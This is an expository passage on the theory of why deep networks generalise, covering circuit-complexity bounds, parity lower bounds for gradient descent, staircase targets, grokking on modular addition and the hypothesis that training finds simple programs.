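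These rates are guaranteed only for a network whose penalised loss is within a constant factor of the global minimum, and Jacot and colleagues expect such a network to be hard to find in general. Proofs that gradient descent drives the training loss to zero don't show that training finds one, because fitting the data is easier than fitting it with a small penalty. In Jacot and colleagues' experiments on random targets, training with ordinary weight decay came close to the predicted rates, but the theorem does not explain why gradient descent found such good solutions.

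### Counting gates

Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, replaces smoothness with a measure that applies to any computation. Consider a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that reads the inputs in binary and writes its output in binary. Let $C(f,\varepsilon)$ be the smallest number of gates that gives an output within $\varepsilon$ of $f$, measured as a root-mean-square error over the inputs. Greater accuracy usually takes more gates, and the exponent $\gamma$ in

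$$C(f,\varepsilon)\le c\,\varepsilon^{-\gamma}$$

describes how many more. If $\gamma=4$, halving the error takes up to 16 times as many gates.

A union bound then limits the true error, much as it does for compressed networks. Each gate has one of three types and at most two inputs, so there are at most $(3T^2)^T$ circuits with $T$ gates. For 1,000 gates, the logarithm of this number is about 14,900. A small circuit approximates the target badly, while a large one belongs to a large class. The squared approximation error is $\varepsilon^2$, and the cost of learning from $m$ examples is about $\varepsilon^{-\gamma}/m$. The two are equal when

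$$\varepsilon^2=m^{-\frac{2}{2+\gamma}}$$

and the true loss of a function that fits the data and has a small circuit is of this order, up to logarithms. The number of inputs does not appear in the exponent.

A task that a small circuit can solve may still need a lot of data. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the test loss of language models fell roughly like $m^{-0.095}$. At that rate, halving the loss takes about 1,500 times as much data. If the formula applied, $\gamma$ would be about 19, but the comparison is loose because the loss for language models is not the squared error.

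### Why averages of hard functions stay cheap

Jacot found that, when $\gamma > 2$, the functions that small circuits can approximate are much better behaved than the circuits themselves. Circuits are discrete, with nothing halfway between an AND gate and an OR gate, so gradual improvement seems a poor way to search for a small one.

Let $f$ be the average of a million functions, each of which needs $\varepsilon^{-4}$ gates for accuracy $\varepsilon$. Building a circuit for every function takes a million times as many gates as building one, but we can approximate $f$ by averaging a random sample of the functions, as in Maurey's lemma. For an error of $1/32$, a sample of about 1,024 functions with about a million gates each is enough, for a total of about 1.07 billion gates.

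Most of this work is unnecessary. We can start from crude approximations and add finer and finer corrections, as in chaining. The corrections get smaller, so we need to compute them for fewer and fewer functions.

| Accuracy | Gates per circuit | Functions sampled | Total gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| 1/2 | 16 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| 1/4 | 256 | 512 | 131,072 |
| 1/8 | 4,096 | 64 | 262,144 |
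| 1/16 | 65,536 | 8 | 524,288 |
| 1/32 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

The total is about 2.1 million gates. Reducing the sampling error to $1/32$ takes about 18 times as many samples at every level, which raises the total to about 37 million gates. This is many times the million gates that one function needs, but the ratio does not grow with the number of functions or with the accuracy.

The trick works only if the finest circuits account for most of the gates. If $\gamma$ is below 2, the crude approximations account for most of them, and the average may need about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ gates, more than any of the functions being averaged. Estimating an average by random sampling is called the Monte Carlo method, so Jacot calls the case $\gamma>2$ "harder than Monte Carlo".

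For $\gamma>2$, the functions with $C(f,\varepsilon)\le c\,\varepsilon^{-\gamma}$ at every accuracy $\varepsilon$ therefore form a nearly convex set. An average of any number of them satisfies the same bound with a somewhat larger constant $c$. Convexity matters because every local minimum of a convex problem is global, so a method that only moves downhill can solve it. But this set is nearly convex in the space of functions, and gradient descent moves through the space of weights.

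### Residual networks as circuits

To connect circuits to something that gradient descent can train, Jacot uses residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds its result to its input. Let $\|\partial f_\theta/\partial\theta_i\|$ be the typical effect on the output of a small change in weight $i$. A simple measure of the network's complexity is

$$R_{\text{lin}}(\theta)=\sum_i|\theta_i|\,\Big\|\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial\theta_i}\Big\|$$

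$R_{\text{lin}}$ is large if many weights are both large and important to the output. We can shrink the network by deleting weights at random, with the unimportant ones more likely to go, and enlarging the rest to compensate. To a first approximation, the output changes by only $\varepsilon$ if about $R_{\text{lin}}^2/\varepsilon^2$ weights remain. If each of a million weights contributes 0.00001 to the sum, $R_{\text{lin}}$ is 10, and 10,000 weights are enough for an error of 0.1. The remaining network is a small circuit because each weight takes only a few arithmetic operations.

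The rigorous proof needs a more complicated measure, $R(\theta)$, which involves the Lipschitz constants of parts of the network. The width and the number of layers do not appear in the resulting bound on the circuit's size.

The proof also converts circuits into networks. It represents true and false as $+1$ and $-1$, and replaces AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum and NOT with a change of sign. A minimum or maximum passes on one of its inputs unchanged, so an error does not grow as it moves through the layers. The product of spectral norms in older bounds may not reflect this. A circuit of $T$ gates becomes a network whose $R$ is about $T$, or somewhat more if the circuit is deep.

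Converting a circuit to a network and back can therefore square its size, since pruning leaves a number of gates proportional to $R^2$. A network that fits the data with the smallest $R(\theta)$ corresponds to a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the best possible. If 1,000 gates are enough, the guarantee allows a million gates. The squaring also weakens the guarantee on how much data is needed. If the best circuits have $\gamma=4$, halving the error takes 8 times as many examples, but the guarantee gives only $\gamma=8$, which means 32 times as many.

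Jacot suspects that the worst case arises only for functions whose intermediate results are very irregular. For a chain of smooth steps, the networks get much closer to the best $\gamma$. If the hardest step has 15 inputs and five derivatives, the best $\gamma$ is 3, and the networks achieve 3.6 instead of the worst-case 6.

The theorem also requires that the target's output not jump, that the approximation be accurate for every input instead of on average, and that circuits with many gates working in parallel count as less complex than deep ones. Jacot considers the last two conditions likely to be artefacts of the proof.

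The paper does not show that training minimises $R(\theta)$. $R(\theta)$ is also awkward to use as a penalty because of its Lipschitz constants. $R_{\text{lin}}$ is easier to differentiate and is convex as a measure on functions, but its link to circuit size is only approximate. In future work, Jacot aims to find a measure with both properties and use it to prove that gradient descent converges to an approximately smallest circuit.

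### Obstacles to a convergence proof

According to Jacot, preliminary work suggests that very large networks have no barriers between poor solutions and good ones, which leaves saddles as the main difficulty. Gradient descent can stay near a saddle for a long time because the gradient there is zero, even though the loss still falls in some directions. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) addresses part of this problem by predicting when a network leaves a saddle.

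Jacot's early results also suggest that each escape roughly corresponds to learning one new part of the circuit, as matrix factorisation learns one component after another. This would make the search much easier for some targets. By the counting formula, there are up to $10^{448}$ circuits with 100 gates but only about $6\times10^{24}$ with 10 gates. If the target is a sum of ten 10-gate circuits, a method that finds them separately needs only ten of the smaller searches. Brute force would still take far too long for each, so gradient descent would also have to find each part efficiently.

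Computer scientists have studied how to find the smallest circuit for a function since the 1950s. The standard version, the minimum circuit size problem, is to decide whether a circuit of a given size can produce a given list of outputs, one for every possible input. No known algorithm does much better than brute force. Whether the problem is NP-complete has been an open question since Leonid Levin's early work on NP-completeness, and *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* (Ilango, 2023) gives evidence that it is.

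Learning resembles a version of the problem in which some outputs are unspecified, because a training set does not list them all. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman explain in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* that this version is hard if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Roughly, the hypothesis is that some standard logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. They describe it as an open question whether the same is true of the version in which every output is specified.

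Murray and Williams point out in *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity* that an efficient algorithm for computing circuit complexity would rule out pseudorandom functions. A small circuit computes each of these functions, but no efficient method can tell its outputs from random ones. If such functions exist, gradient descent cannot efficiently learn every target that has a small circuit. A network that learned a pseudorandom function could predict its outputs on unseen inputs. That is impossible for random labels, so the predictions would distinguish the function from a random one. A convergence proof therefore has to assume more about the target than that it has a small circuit.

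### Short rules that gradients barely detect

The same problem arises with much simpler rules. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, compare two ways to learn a rule that a short program can compute. One is to try every program in order of length and keep the first that fits the training data. If the rule has a program of length $L$ over an alphabet of $A$ symbols, the error with probability at least $1-\delta$ is at most

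$$\frac{L\ln A+\ln(2L^2/\delta)}{m}$$

For a program of 20 symbols from an alphabet of 10, about 560 examples guarantee an error of at most 10%. But there are $10^{20}$ such programs, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3,000 years.

The other way is to train a network by SGD, which avoids the search but can need far more data. The standard example is parity. Each input is a list of $n$ random bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones among $k$ particular positions is odd or even. The learner does not know the positions, so there are $N=\binom nk$ possible rules. Any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs, so every wrong guess has the same accuracy, however many of the positions it gets right.

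A gradient is the average, over examples, of the label multiplied by some quantity. Different parities are uncorrelated, so that quantity can be noticeably correlated with only a few of the $N$ rules, and its typical correlation with a rule is at most about $1/\sqrt N$. With 50 relevant positions out of 100, this bound is about $3\times10^{-15}$, so the gradient is almost the same whichever rule is true.

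Singhal and colleagues prove a lower bound for a simplified form of SGD that uses fresh examples, updates one weight at a time, and rounds each example's gradient to $b$ bits. To reach an error of 25% or less on every parity of this kind, it needs a number of examples at least proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt N}{2^b}$$

With 8 bits and 50 positions out of 100, the bound is about $10^{12}$, leaving out the constant. About 280 examples would be enough for a learner that could check every rule. With 32 bits, a precision that many people use, the bound weakens to about 74,000. It also does not cover ordinary training, which reuses examples.

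Each parity example is a linear equation in 100 unknown bits, so Gaussian elimination finds the rule from little more than 100 examples. The difficulty of parity comes from learning through averaged gradients.

Singhal and colleagues also ran experiments on parity, pattern matching and primality testing. They had a pretrained language model propose programs and kept the one that did best on held-out data. This method often recovered the exact rule from 200 examples. Transformers that they trained by SGD commonly fitted the training examples without finding the short program, and failed to generalise reliably to longer inputs.

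### Targets that the gradient can detect

A target that contains parity-like parts can still be easy if simpler parts lead up to them. Take inputs of $+1$ and $-1$ and compare two targets:

$$y=x_1x_2x_3\qquad\text{and}\qquad y=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$$

The product $x_1x_2x_3$ is a parity of three positions. It is uncorrelated with each input, so at the start of training gradient descent doesn't consistently push any input weight in one direction. The longer sum is called a staircase. Its average product with $x_1$ is 1, so gradient descent immediately increases the weight on $x_1$.

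Once a hidden unit is active only when $x_1=1$, the average of $y\,x_2$ over the examples that activate it is 1, because the term $x_1x_2$ equals $x_2$ on those examples. The unit then starts to use $x_2$. Once it is active only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, the same happens for $x_3$. For the plain product, the corresponding average for $x_2$ is zero even after a unit depends on $x_1$.

Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues proved in 2022 that a condition called the merged-staircase property is necessary and nearly sufficient for SGD to learn certain targets with a two-layer network. These targets depend on only a few of many binary inputs, and the number of training examples may grow only in proportion to the number of inputs. So with that many examples, this kind of training provably learns some rules with short descriptions but cannot learn others.

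Multi-index targets are a related family of functions that depend on only a few directions in the input space. Jacot and colleagues note that the amount of data a shallow network needs for such targets depends on the number of those directions, not on the dimension of that space. This result again concerns the best network within a class. Gradient descent still has to find the directions, and how long that takes depends on the target.

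Suppose the target depends on one direction in 1,000 dimensions. A hidden unit with random weights has an alignment of about 0.03 with that direction. If the target has a linear part, the gradient towards the right direction does not depend on the alignment. If the target's lowest-order part is quadratic, the gradient is proportional to the alignment, and if it is cubic, to the alignment squared, which is about 0.001. Gradient descent needs much more data to learn the cubic kind, although all three kinds are equally simple to describe.

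These results cover learning as well as which networks exist. They explain why structure in the data is necessary, but they rely on idealised inputs. It remains uncertain whether photographs or text contain enough simple correlations to guide training from step to step.

### Two solutions to modular addition

A network can fit the same training data for modular addition in two very different ways, and researchers have watched a network change from one to the other. Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number, such as 113. There are 12,769 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on 30% of these pairs, building on an observation that Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022.

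The network soon got every training pair right but did no better than chance on unseen pairs. Nothing seemed to change for thousands of steps. Then accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% within a few thousand steps, an effect known as grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the final network computes its answer. It places each number on a circle, as on a clock face with 113 hours, and uses trigonometric identities to add the angles. It does this on several circles at once, which it goes around at different speeds. The score for a candidate answer $c$ to the sum of $a$ and $b$ is roughly

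$$\sum_k\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\Big)$$

over a handful of speeds $k$. For the right answer, every cosine is 1. A single slow circle would hardly separate neighbouring answers, since for $k=1$ the cosine for an answer that is off by one is 0.998. For $k=52$, it is −0.97, so using several speeds leaves only the right answer with a high total. When the researchers removed parts of this mechanism, performance changed as they expected.

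Early in training the weights had no such structure, and the network presumably stored the training pairs in something like a lookup table. The table and the trigonometric method fit the training pairs about equally well, so the training loss alone can't explain the change.

In this case weight decay favours the trigonometric method over the table. A table needs separate weights for thousands of unrelated facts, while the trigonometric method uses the same few weights for every pair, so it reaches a low loss with smaller weights overall. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights after the training loss has almost stopped falling, and the trigonometric method gradually takes over. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumps slightly later, as the remains of the table disappear.

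Grokking therefore shows that gradient descent with a penalty can move from a memorised solution to a simpler one, which is the step that the compositional theorems assume. But weight decay is an explicit term in training, so the experiment is weaker evidence about implicit bias. Weight decay also cannot explain why the networks of Zhang and colleagues generalised to real images without it. The task is also tiny, and the training set contained almost a third of all possible inputs.

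### Does deep learning search for simple programs?

Some researchers, especially at AI companies and among those who study the inner workings of networks, hold the broader hypothesis that deep learning succeeds because it finds simple programs that explain the data. A program here is any solution that combines small operations, each with few inputs.

The ideal is Solomonoff induction, a method from the 1960s that considers every program consistent with the data and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can carry it out exactly, but Jacot presents circuit minimisation as a weaker version that is computable.

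Grokking is their clearest example. They also point to an image classifier in which Chris Olah and colleagues traced a unit that responds to dogs' heads. Its strongest connections came from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, and many categories shared the same simple parts. The hypothesis would also explain the random-label experiments, because real labels have a short explanation that training can find, while random labels can only be memorised.

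Supporters of the hypothesis concede that it has serious gaps. Researchers have fully decoded only a few networks, most of them small or unusually constrained, and explanations of large language models usually cover only a small part of what the models do. Researchers also have no agreed definition of the program a network has learned. A lookup table and an algorithm can compute the same function on a finite set of inputs, so the definition must depend on the weights. But the weights can change smoothly from implementing one to implementing the other, with no obvious point at which the program changes.

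The guarantees for small circuits cannot explain how gradient descent would find simple programs so efficiently, given that searching through programs directly is intractable. One suggestion is that programs with shared parts lie close together in the space of weights, so training can build complicated programs from simple ones. Nobody has made this precise enough to prove.

Some supporters call this process "program synthesis". Critics object that the term already names an established field, which searches for programs by other means, including brute force. When the claim is put in plainer terms, they find it almost too obvious to dispute, since it is hard to say what else a network that generalises could be doing. They expect training to find solutions that are fairly simple but not the simplest, and whose parts depend on one another in messy and fragile ways.

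In its strongest form, the hypothesis implies that a network will learn from few examples any rule that has a short program. This is false for parity under the kind of SGD that Singhal and colleagues analyse. A weaker version is that training prefers simple programs among those it can reach. To test it, we need to know which programs training can reach, and the staircase results show this only for small networks and artificial data.
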